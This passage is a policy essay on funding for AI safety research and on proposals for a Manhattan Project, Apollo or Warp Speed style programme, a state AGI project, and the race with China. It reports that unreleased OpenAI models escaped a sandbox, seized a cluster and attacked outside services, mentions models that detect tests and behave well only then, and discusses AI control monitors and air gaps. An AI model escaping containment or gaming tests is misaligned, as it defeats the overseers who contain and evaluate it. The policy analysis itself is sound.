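CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, has a small budget, and sources disagree on the amount. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes the agreement as providing "up to" $10 million of this for CAISI. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's funding at $11 million. IFP gives CAISI's operating budget as $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million a year to do what the administration has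 asked of it.

The administration asked to increase CAISI's funding to $28 million in 2027, even though it also asked to cut NIST's total budget from $1.18 billion to $854 million, excluding projects that members of Congress had added. But Gates and Szakal list American dominance in AI among the purposes of the extra money, along with testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, so some of it might do little for safety.

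CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. One was hired and fired within days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In June a committee of the House of Representatives approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*). The bill would make it harder for a president to close the centre.

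In the autumn the administration renamed its AI testing centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. In November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. AP put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets.

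Some people told AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. The centre's silence is a more immediate loss, because when it publishes a test result, other researchers can check it and other developers can learn from it. If the centre reports only to the White House, the public gets much less for its money, even if the budget triples.

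### Canada, Germany and the European Union

Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its AI Safety Institute, which opened in 2024. Part of the research goes through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and both bodies also support the Alignment Project. Supporting this shared fund is a reasonable choice for a smaller country, because Canada can use published methods no matter who paid for them and avoids the cost of running another competition for many of the same researchers.

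The European Union mostly funds AI safety through research networks and contracts. It helps fund ELSA, a network of institutions that study safe and secure AI. CISPA, a publicly funded information security research centre in Saarbrücken, Germany, coordinates the network. In 2025 the European Commission also offered about €9 million in contracts for help testing the most capable models for risks such as weapons knowledge and loss of control. The Commission needs this expertise to enforce the EU's AI Act. Unlike the British and American testers, it will have legal powers to act on the results.

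### One private grant larger than the British fund

In 2026 the largest sums for AI safety research outside the companies came from philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gave $160 million that year to Resolution, the non-profit that Irving founded after leaving the British institute. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* and Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) both report the amount. The grant is the foundation's largest for AI safety so far, and more than four times what the Alignment Project divided among 60 projects.

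| Recipient or programme | Who pays | Approximate amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Coefficient Giving | $160 million | One research organisation |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA | $79 million (£59 million) | Several groups of projects, 2024–27 |
| Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving | More than $70 million | One research organisation, for two years |
| Alignment Project | UK AI Security Institute and partners | $36 million (£27 million) | 60 projects |
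| CAISI | US government | $11 million a year | Government testing and research |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF and private donors | $10.9 million | 11 projects |

The table converts pounds at the rate OpenAI used for its own grant. It leaves out programmes that mainly use AI to speed up science, such as the American government's Genesis Mission, because making AI safer is not their purpose.

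Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Coefficient Giving also decides much faster than a government. Resolution received its money six weeks after the first conversation. Another grant, $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, took 12 days. At the Alignment Project, more than five months passed between the deadline and the announcement. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development worked at a similar speed.

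A government could copy some of this, but it has good reasons to be slower, because it has to treat applicants fairly and explain its choices to taxpayers. A foundation can fund someone because its staff know and trust him, but a ministry that gave $160 million to its own former chief scientist after six weeks of talks would rightly face an inquiry.

Resolution wants better reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well on long, difficult tasks that nobody can fully check. It plans to combine mathematical theory with experiments and to have AI systems do much of the research. It concedes that all of its approaches could fail. Resolution intends to publish its results openly unless they might be dangerous. If it succeeds, any developer could use its methods.

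Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution has a base of $108 million. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. These conditions measure Resolution's ability to grow and use the money, which is easier to judge than whether it has made AI safer.

Irving and his colleagues considered joining an AI company but decided against it, partly because they might need to warn the public if they found only obstacles, and they thought this would be easier from outside. Coefficient Giving is their only funder for now, and they hope to raise more from several sources later. They expect some of the new money in the field to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic sells shares to the public, so even independent research may rely on money that depends on the success of the companies it studies.

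### What can these programmes show for the money?

The Alignment Project's researchers have had their grants for less than a year. They will publish papers, but their methods can make AI safer only if developers adopt them. Irving and his colleagues, whose team chose these projects, write that no non-profit working on the theory of alignment has yet changed how companies build their most advanced systems.

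A more encouraging example is AI control, which studies how to limit the harm a model could do even if it were trying to get around its overseers. Irving recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that no developer had such defences when the British institute started work on them, so its researchers had to simulate some and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced systems that monitor what their models do. Irving is pleased but does not claim that the institute caused this. Redwood Research, a philanthropically funded non-profit, also did pioneering work on AI control, and the companies had their own reasons to act.

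The institute's influence on policy is easier to trace. In his first days there, Irving helped check the technical wording of the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. He adds that much of the institute's effect on government decisions is not public. He was in a position to know, but outsiders cannot check the claim.

The British institute recruited senior people from leading AI companies, but it has now lost its chief scientist, Irving, and part of its alignment team. Irving gives family reasons for returning to California and remains an adviser to the institute, so it would be unfair to attribute his departure to a larger salary. Still, Resolution pays well above what universities and charities normally offer, which may attract other government researchers.

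These researchers are still working on safety. Public money helped bring a team together, and a foundation then gave it far more money. A government may reasonably see this as a success, even if it has to start hiring again.

Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Resolution admits that it may make the shortage worse by recruiting from the same small group, and it does not plan to hire beginners who need a lot of supervision. Training those beginners may be the best use of a modest public budget, because universities already know how to do it and a foundation that expects powerful AI within a few years has less reason to pay for a four-year doctorate.

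The institute's announcement of the first 60 grants describes what the researchers hope to do, but it does not explain how anyone will judge the programme. In a few years, the institute could run a fair test by comparing the 60 teams it funded with the 41 it shortlisted but did not fund. It could look at what each group published, which methods developers adopted, and how many people stayed in safety research. Howell did something similar with energy companies that narrowly won or missed a grant. With only 101 teams, the comparison could easily miss a real effect, especially if a few projects account for most of the benefit. Coefficient Giving may also fund many of the unsuccessful teams, in which case the two groups would look alike even if money made a large difference.

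## What would a Manhattan Project for AI safety consist of?

Public money for AI safety has gone mostly to separate research grants and small testing centres. Several writers want one large programme instead, and they tend to compare it to the Manhattan Project. Their plans otherwise have little in common. One would have the government train dangerous AI systems, another would employ tens of thousands of researchers, and the cheapest would need only a few hundred processors and about a hundred technical staff.

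### Hammond's five functions

The economist Samuel Hammond made his proposal in May 2023 in Politico's *We need a Manhattan Project for AI safety*, and gave the details a week later in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He thought Washington's usual procedures, in which agencies consult one another and invite public comment, were too slow for the advances in AI he expected. He also opposed pausing research on more powerful AI. He wanted the government to try to master AI rather than slow it down, as the original project had done with atomic weapons.

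The project would start by coordinating the companies. Officials would compel the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on common safety rules, which Hammond hoped would stop them from racing. The rules would sort research into three tiers:

| Tier | Kind of work | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Using or extending existing models, which covers nearly all commercial products | Nothing |
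| Orange | Models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, the leading model of the time | Disclose its plans confidentially, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the model's parameters private |
| Red | The largest and riskiest training runs | Train only in secure government data centres, under official supervision |

Officials could use the amount of computing in a training run as a rough dividing line, and lower that line if someone found a more efficient way to train.

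The government would also build those data centres. The most secure would have no connection to outside networks (an "air gap"), so that a powerful AI system could not escape onto the internet. This looks more sensible now than it may have in 2023, because in July 2026, as IFP recounts, several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal sandbox (software meant to isolate them), took over a computing cluster and attacked outside services. A physical gap would be harder to cross, though people would still have to carry data and software across it.

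Third, the project would make the companies work together on safety research and train their riskiest models in these buildings. Hammond wanted the government to pay for models far more powerful than any company could profitably build, including some it had reason to think were dangerous. Researchers would also train models to behave badly to study how AI goes wrong. The government would then know what more powerful AI could do years before companies could afford to build it.

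The fourth function is to let academics examine the inside of large models for interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. OpenAI had recently used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Only about 1,000 of the explanations, or 0.3%, accounted for at least 80% of what the neuron did. Hammond argued that companies had little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on models that were easier to understand but performed worse, so the government should fund them. Independent safety groups would help set the research priorities so that the project did not duplicate or crowd out their work.

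Finally, the project would give government agencies a place to train their own models. This would protect sensitive data and make the state less dependent on a few companies, but this part of the project has the least to do with safety.

Hammond thought several billion dollars would be enough. He estimated that training GPT-4 cost at most $200 million, so $4 billion would have paid for 20 such runs. The four largest American technology companies now invest that much roughly every two days. The most distinctive part of Hammond's plan was for the government to build models years ahead of the companies' own, which his budget would no longer allow. The government could still learn a great deal, for much less money, by requiring companies to let officials examine their unreleased models.

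He accepted that the project might accidentally create a superintelligence, but said he would rather this happened under controlled conditions. If alignment is as hard as the pessimists believe, he wrote, then either everyone is "dead anyway" or the project will produce solid evidence for shutting AI research down. This is the weakest part of his argument. Even if companies would eventually build the same system, his project would build it years earlier, taking away time that safety researchers might have used well.

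### The San Francisco Project

A sociologist at the University of Chicago proposed a different project in Salon the same month. He wanted governments to fund an international effort even more ambitious than the Manhattan Project, which he named the San Francisco Project after the centre of the AI industry. It would aim to solve the technical problem of building safe AI before anyone built AGI. He found the case for slowing AI down compelling, but thought a slowdown was politically infeasible because too much profit was at stake, so he proposed speeding up safety research instead.

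The project could be a single air-gapped facility that housed the researchers and their computers. It could be a set of large grants for safety laboratories shared between universities. Or it could be a series of prizes, perhaps including $1 billion for a complete solution to alignment.

These are very different policies. A single facility could control which findings were released, which would matter if the research also made AI more capable. Grants would let researchers stay where they were and start sooner. A prize would require judges to decide whether a method would still work on systems more powerful than any they could test. McGinnis rejected prizes for a similar reason.

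The proposal does not specify a total budget, staff size or managing agency. It also does not require companies to hand anything over, so the project might end up studying only the models they chose to share. The author insists that the project stay "laser-focused" on safety to avoid also advancing capabilities, but the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback suggests that good intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

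### Byrd's tens of thousands of researchers

Byrd (2024), in *A+AI*, recommends a crash project with a longer list of aims. In the near term, it would make language models more reliable and easier to explain, and improve methods for labelling AI-generated material and detecting fakes. In the longer term, it would work on aligning AI agents. Byrd wants the project under international control, perhaps through the network of AI safety institutes that ten countries and the European Union agreed to form in May 2024. He does not think the American institute should run the project, because the institute belongs to one country and is part of an agency that mainly sets standards.

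He thinks the project would need many thousands of researchers, perhaps tens of thousands, to have much effect. The Manhattan Project employed about 40,500 people at its peak, not counting construction workers. He also cites an appeal by Yoshua Bengio and others for companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. If there is one safety researcher for every 30 others, reaching a third of the workforce would take 15 times as many safety researchers.

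Byrd suspects, however, that there were really only about 500 safety researchers, against 50,000 to 100,000 others. To make up a third of the total, safety researchers must number half as many as everyone else:

safety researchers needed = other AI researchers ÷ 2

That is 25,000 to 50,000 people, 50 to 100 times as many as he thought existed. No programme could train that many specialists within a few years, so it would have to recruit them from capability research or rely on AI systems to do much of the work.

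### A national centre for testing and warnings

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* is much more modest. It proposes expanding CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, into CAISI+. CAISI+ would test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities and for behaviour such as deception. It would also fund and conduct research on alignment, control and security.

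In an emergency, the centre would warn the president directly. Its director would be the president's main adviser on AI risks, and could put warnings in the daily intelligence briefing and call urgent meetings of senior security officials. Rotblat and Szilard had no such direct channel to the president. However, a director whom the president can dismiss may hesitate to deliver bad news.

CAISI+ would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, with 80 to 150 technical staff. Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. The memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced processors would be enough for testing, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train one of its Llama models.

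Security is harder to provide than computing. Some tests require a full copy of the model, and anyone who stole that copy could use it. The memo cites researchers who believe that no existing data centre or AI laboratory could reliably keep out a hostile state's spies. The government would therefore have to start designing a secure building long in advance. Without one, the centre could not safely hold companies' models and could do only limited testing.

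Companies would provide access voluntarily at first, while the White House studied whether officials needed legal powers to demand it. Congress would authorise the centre for five years. After three years, government auditors would review its performance and the National Academies, which advise the government on science, would judge the quality of its research. None of the other three plans includes such outside reviews.

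| | Hammond's project | San Francisco Project | Byrd's crash project | CAISI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learn how powerful AI fails before companies build it | Solve alignment before AGI | Reduce many threats, from fakes to misaligned agents | Detect extreme risks, warn the president and fund research |
| Budget | Several billion dollars | Not stated, apart from a possible $1 billion prize | Not stated | $155–275 million to set up, then $67–155 million a year |
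| Staff | Not stated | Not stated | Thousands or tens of thousands | 80–150 technical staff |
| Who runs it | US Department of Energy or another civilian agency | Not stated | An international body | US Department of Commerce |
| What companies hand over | Their plans, their models for testing, and their riskiest training runs | Nothing stated | Nothing stated | Models for testing, voluntarily at first |
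| Sign of success | Better understanding of failures, or evidence for a shutdown | A complete solution to alignment | A small first team would clarify the aims | Milestones and outside reviews |

CAISI+ is too small to really count as a Manhattan Project. Even its highest annual budget is only about a thousandth of the $125 billion that would match the original's peak share of the economy. But it is the only one of the four that a government could start next month without first having to define it.

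### Do researchers agree on what they are trying to build?

Kaushik and Korda, in *Panic about overhyped AI risk*, object to any comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. They argue that nuclear weapons have no use except destruction and are controlled only by states, while AI covers everything from social media to medical diagnosis and private citizens can easily use it. In another passage, which Byrd quotes, they argue against a crash project because ten thousand researchers would have "ten thousand different ideas" of what AI safety means and how to achieve it.

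Byrd sees some truth in this but does not consider it fatal. He would start with a fairly small team, including philosophers, to work out what the project should do, and then expand quickly.

The Manhattan Project's scientists also disagreed, but only about how to reach their goal. They had five ways to make the explosive, and the government funded all five. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *How Trump can make AI safe* recommends doing the same for AI by funding several ambitious lines of research at once. This works when everyone would recognise success, whichever method achieved it. AI safety researchers often disagree about the goal as well. One might want to stop chatbots from inventing facts and another to stop a future system from deceiving its developers, and either could succeed without helping the other.

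Byrd's answer, that a small team could settle the matter by choosing a few goals, is reasonable. But a team that is still deciding what the problem is resembles the uranium committee of 1940 more than the Army's project of 1942, and it may take years to reach the point where tens of thousands of people would be useful.

### Why one explosion was enough

The Trinity test showed within seconds that the plutonium bomb worked. The scientists were so sure of the uranium design that they did not test it before the attack on Hiroshima. A bomb has to explode only once, so a single successful test proves that the design can work. To say that an AI system is aligned is to make a claim about everything it will do, including in situations its developers never imagined. No number of successful tests can prove that claim, though a single failure can disprove it.

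Suppose testers try a model in n situations, chosen at random from those it will meet in ordinary use, and it behaves well in all of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a perfect result is (1 − p)^n. Testers who want to be 95% confident can rule out only those failure rates that would make a perfect result less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot rule out is given by

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

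A model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still fail three times in every 10,000 uses. If people used it 100 million times a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures. Most might be trivial, but to rule out a catastrophic failure that happens once in a billion uses, testers would need to run about three billion tests.

The formula also depends on the tests resembling real use. If a model can detect tests, it may behave well only during them. No one can safely test the most important case, in which a very powerful system has a real opportunity to do irreversible harm. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a good result may soon apply to a system that hardly anyone uses.

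### Apollo as a model

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) proposes an open, civilian AI programme modelled on the Apollo moon programme. Chessen is a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Martell was the first chief AI officer of the US Defense Department. They argue that a secret, military AI project would concentrate power in a few hands and make the public distrust AI, much as they think the bomb turned people against nuclear power. They also argue that an open civilian programme would be less likely to start a militarised race with China.

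They estimate that a programme taking Apollo's share of the economy would cost about $100 billion a year today. Their own programme aims for American leadership in AGI and has seven parts: spreading AI through society, building useful civilian applications, funding neglected kinds of AI research, studying safety and security, collecting data, producing more energy, and diplomacy with China. They would invest "heavily" in safety but do not say what share of the money it should get.

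This version of Apollo leaves out the single goal that probably helped the original most. President Kennedy asked NASA to land a man on the moon and return him safely to Earth before the end of the decade. A programme with seven parts is more like the failed energy bill of 2009, which had seven goals.

Kennedy's wording also made safety part of the goal, so NASA could not have claimed success if the astronauts had died on the way home. When a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967, NASA flew no crews for about 20 months while it redesigned the spacecraft, despite its deadline and its Soviet rival. An AI programme would benefit from the same approach. However, a badly aligned AI system might give no warning as obvious as a fire.

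Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, also calls for an Apollo project, but he wants governments to prevent AGI rather than build it. Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. He would limit the computing behind any model's output to 10^27 arithmetic operations, more than anyone had used to train a system when he wrote. Below that limit, public money would help build AI tools that people could reliably control.

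His project has four parts. It would develop security features for AI chips, so that governments could enforce the limit. It would improve mathematical proofs that a program has a certain property, such as an off switch that always works. It would use AI to rewrite existing software to be provably secure. And it would pay scientists to use AI in their own research.

Most of this is easier to check than alignment. For example, a chip could prove roughly where it is by answering a signal from a station at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay before the reply arrives sets a limit on the distance:

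maximum distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

A chip that replies within a hundredth of a second must be within 1,500 kilometres of the station, whatever its owner claims.

Aguirre also asks developers to give a numerical probability that a system will fail and a good reason to believe it. This is an excellent standard, but mathematicians can currently meet it only for short programs and simple properties.

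### Operation Warp Speed as a model

The US government launched Operation Warp Speed, a partnership with private companies, in May 2020 to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, and regulators authorised the first one in December. The economist Sebastien Laye proposes a similar partnership for AI in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025). The government would set goals and tests, fund a few ambitious research projects, help coordinate computing power and protect companies from spies. The companies would do most of the research.

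Laye wants the partnership to produce an AI system that can do ten years of AI research in one, so his plan is a way to reach AGI sooner rather than a safety programme. But a reason he gives for partnership also applies to safety. At a workshop he describes on the government's role in advanced AI, six forecasters and five policy experts doubted that the government could manage development directly, because nearly all the leading researchers work for private companies.

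A safety programme could make better use of another feature of Warp Speed, the advance purchase. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer and its partner BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators accepted the vaccine.

The vaccine programme had a good standard to use. Companies gave some volunteers the vaccine and others a placebo, then compared how many fell ill:

efficacy = 1 − (illness rate with vaccine ÷ illness rate with placebo)

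Regulators asked for Covid vaccines to have an efficacy of at least 50%. In Pfizer's trial, 8 people fell ill in the vaccine group and 162 in a placebo group of about the same size, an efficacy of 95%. A virus infects people in a trial just as it does outside one, so the result was a good guide to how well the vaccine would work. AI has no safety test this reliable, so a large advance purchase would have the same weakness as a prize for the safest model.

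### Proposals from 2026

By 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of the research at AI companies, and people began to ask what governments should do if this became dangerous. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking the US government to support international work on tools and rules for controlling the speed of automated AI development. IFP points out that the letter does not specifically justify its claims and that many policies would satisfy it.

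IFP proposes a conditional version, in which government and industry would decide in advance which automated research is likely to be dangerous, and at what point. If a company reached that point, the government would encourage it to move researchers and computing power away from that work. The company could reassign them to safety research, strengthening society's defences against AI, or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

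This could produce far more safety research than a new public laboratory, because it draws on resources the companies already have. A tenth of what the four largest technology companies are investing this year is more than $70 billion. But a company could also comply by using the freed computing power to sell more AI products, which it already wants to do. If the government cares mainly about safety, it should require that a minimum share go to safety research. IFP also leaves open how to persuade a leading company to redirect its most valuable resources when they are most useful to it.

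IFP wants CAISI to have 184 staff, some of them working inside the companies. The centre could also sign contracts with companies to subsidise computing for their alignment teams. This would give those teams access to frontier models, which most academics lack, but the companies might then spend less of their own money on the teams.

Countries that agreed to slow down would need a way to detect cheating. According to IFP, barely 50 people in the world work on technology for this. Sensors could record a data centre's electricity use, which gives some indication of what its computers are doing. Inspectors could repeat a small sample of the calculations to check whether they matched the owner's report. Or a trusted AI system could examine confidential records, report only whether the owner had broken the agreement, and then have its memory erased.

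Here the arithmetic that makes alignment so hard to prove helps the inspectors. If a company misreports a fraction f of its calculations and inspectors repeat n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

Inspectors who make 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching a company that misreports 1% of its calculations. But they must know that they are sampling from all of the company's computers, so IFP also wants intelligence agencies to look for hidden data centres.

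IFP suggests that government, companies and charities form a consortium to develop these tools. The consortium would run a contest in which each team received a small cluster of computers and made mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. Of these proposals, the contest comes closest to the clear test that the atomic scientists had, although it would test whether people can enforce a safety agreement, not whether an AI system is safe.

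### What governments have adopted

Governments have adopted only parts of these plans. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered companies to notify the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of safety tests, much as Hammond's orange tier would have. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish how they manage serious risks, including from models they use only internally. According to IFP, neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose its models' escape in July 2026.

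In June and July 2026, members of Congress introduced two bills that would require companies to report such incidents to the government. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would give companies 72 hours to report. Neither bill had become law when IFP published its proposals.

Governments have been slower to provide money. The administration requested a larger budget for CAISI in 2027, but it is still less than half of the lowest annual figure for CAISI+. Of the research in these plans, the parts closest to Aguirre's have done best at attracting funding, because Britain's ARIA is already paying for work on mathematical proof and secure software. No public programme for AI safety yet approaches the several billion dollars that Hammond proposed in 2023, when a leading model cost far less to build.

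## Would a state AI project make the race more dangerous?

Most plans for a Manhattan Project in AI safety would leave companies to build the most capable systems. Other writers want the US government to take charge of building AGI and to finish before China. They argue that a government could keep the system more secure than a company could and handle it more carefully. Critics expect a government AGI project to provoke rivals, speed up the race and give too much power to a small group.

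### The case for building AGI under the government

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made AGI the subject of its first recommendation of the year. The recommendation, quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, but did not require the AGI to be safe. Congress would let officials sign long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give the project first claim on scarce supplies, which the Manhattan Project also had during the war. The companies would still do the work, so the result could be anything from a very large subsidy to a state project, depending on how much control the contracts gave officials.

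Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued, partly on safety grounds, that the US government should take over the development of advanced AI. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he predicted that AI would soon automate AI research and then quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. He expected the government to do so by 2027 or 2028.

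Aschenbrenner reasoned that a country with superintelligence even a year or two before its rivals would have a decisive military advantage. But a trained model is a file, and a spy who copies it ends the lead at once. He thought companies could not keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, and that only a government could vet the staff, guard the buildings and isolate the computers well enough. He also thought superintelligence was too powerful to be controlled by a chief executive, and belonged under a military chain of command and the courts.

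The claim about security has support from a RAND Corporation finding, cited by Hastings-Woodhouse, that companies may be unable to protect their models from the most capable states without government help. But a government can help to guard a data centre without owning what is inside it, and governments also lose secrets. Fuchs passed the Manhattan Project's design for the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. In 2017 criminals and hostile states attacked computers around the world with hacking tools leaked from the US National Security Agency.

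Aschenbrenner argued that American companies racing one another cannot safely slow down, because each expects the others to continue. A single government project would have no domestic rival, so it could use part of its lead over China for safety research. He thought a two-year lead would leave a reasonable margin for this, but a two-month lead would not.

This works only if the project absorbs every leading American developer. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act might make that possible. The law lets a president control the supply of essential materials and compel companies to accept defence contracts, so the government could take the computing power that rival projects need. She adds that lawyers dispute whether the government could go this far without Congress or the courts.

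The project also needs a lead over China that it can use up. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, puts the American lead in frontier models at two to three months, down from more than a year. Merging several companies into one organisation could easily take longer than that. Aschenbrenner would reply that better security would lengthen the lead by stopping China from copying American work. But security would lengthen it only to the extent that Chinese developers depend on copying, and by most accounts they also have good ideas of their own.

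### How a safety purpose becomes a race for supremacy

A government that wants a lead in AI so that it can be careful would start by building the same thing as one that wants to dominate, so a foreign government could not tell from outside which it was. Even if the project's founders were sincere, their successors could use the lead differently, and a cautious rival would have to plan for that.

The project's own incentives would also push it toward racing. Because capability is easier to demonstrate than safety, a project that had to justify its budget to Congress would tend to report on its lead over China. The budget is also easier to defend when the foreign threat looks worse, which is a reason to be suspicious of threat assessments made by the people who receive the money. The atomic scientists in Chicago went on fearing a German bomb for months after American intelligence had largely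 ruled one out.

American officials already talk about AI mostly as a contest. Gibbons quotes the energy secretary, Chris Wright, calling the race "Manhattan Project 2". Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a post in which his department promised that the United States would win. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". These officials were not running a safety project, so their words do not show that one has gone wrong. But an AGI project would probably belong to one of their departments, and Hegseth would rather risk imperfect alignment than move too slowly.

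Companies helped to spread this view. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing began with China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned senators that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones if they were restricted in technologies such as facial recognition. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post to tell President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War."

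Some of the people who say this surely believe it, and China may well try to build superintelligence whatever the United States does. But The Cipher Brief describes Chinese AI as a crowded commercial market in which companies compete on price and on how quickly they get products into use. If that is right, an American crash programme could give the Chinese government its best reason yet to start its own.

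### Would rivals sabotage the project?

Less than two months after his advertisement, Wang co-wrote one of the main arguments against a Manhattan Project for AI. His co-authors on *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A state that got superintelligence well before anyone else could dominate its rivals, or could lose control of the system and endanger everyone.
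2. Rival governments would find both outcomes intolerable.
3. They would see the project coming, because it needs huge data centres and thousands of staff.
4. They could damage it much more cheaply than they could match it, first by hacking its training runs and eventually by bombing its buildings.
5. They would therefore threaten to stop it, and carry out the threat if necessary.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think it already exists to some degree and could keep the peace, provided every government understands that its rivals will not let it race for control.

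China's temptation to sabotage an American project depends heavily on how much it expects to lose if the project succeeds. Suppose Chinese leaders think the project has a 40% chance of success, and that China would lose 100 units of whatever it values if it succeeded. A cyberattack that cut the chance to 30% would be worth 10 units to them, so they would attack if they expected to lose less than that from retaliation. If China would lose only 10 units from an American success, the same attack would be worth 1 unit, and few leaders would risk it. The Cipher Brief takes a view closer to the second case, that AI improves continuously and has no single threshold that gives one country a decisive advantage.

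History only partly supports the argument. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear plants before its first test in 1964, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, but neither did. Nobody has bombed the weapons programme of a state that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Covert hacking seems much more likely, since the victim may not be sure who did it.

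Defenders of a state project can also point out that the argument applies to private companies. A government that feared American superintelligence would want to stop it whether OpenAI or the Pentagon was building it. This is the best reply, but I don't think it is complete.

A government that announces a race for AGI gives its rivals reason to expect the worst, while a company can at least claim to be building a commercial product.

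This argument also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's. Deterrence by sabotage requires each country to be able to see how far the others have got and to interfere. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that security would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough to let rival states monitor progress. If a project were as secure as Aschenbrenner wants, China could not tell how advanced it was, and that uncertainty might lead China to attack early.

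### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue more generally that if two assumptions used to justify a race are true, racing is self-defeating. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give whoever controls it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally. A rival facing permanent defeat might go to war to prevent it. Competition would leave too little time to make the system controllable, so the winner might lose control of it. If the winner did keep control, a few people would hold enough power to end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

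People often describe an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead, because a country that races alone still risks losing control of its own system. Each side would prefer that both hold back, and races only because it fears that the other will. Some invented payoffs for one country show the difference:

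| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a trust dilemma | 3 | 1 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 1 |

Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4q on average. In the trust dilemma, racing is worth

3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q

so holding back is better whenever q is above 50%. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 1 + 4q, which is always more than 4q, and no amount of trust helps. Monitoring can lower the trust that a trust dilemma requires. If a country could catch a cheating rival early enough to get 0.8 instead of 0, it would do better to hold back whenever q was above about 17%.

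The argument depends on what leaders believe about alignment. A president who thinks American engineers can control superintelligence will see a prize of 5 for racing alone and will not feel trapped. He will act on that belief even if it is wrong, and someone in his government will probably be telling him that alignment is nearly solved. Evidence about how hard alignment is would therefore be useful for diplomacy as well as engineering, and a government could pay for that evidence without starting a race.

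Supporters of a race can also argue that China would not keep an agreement. They have a point, since very few people are working on technology to verify compliance. But that is a reason to build the technology quickly. It supports a crash programme for AGI only if verification technology is impossible to build or would come too late.

### Who would control the project?

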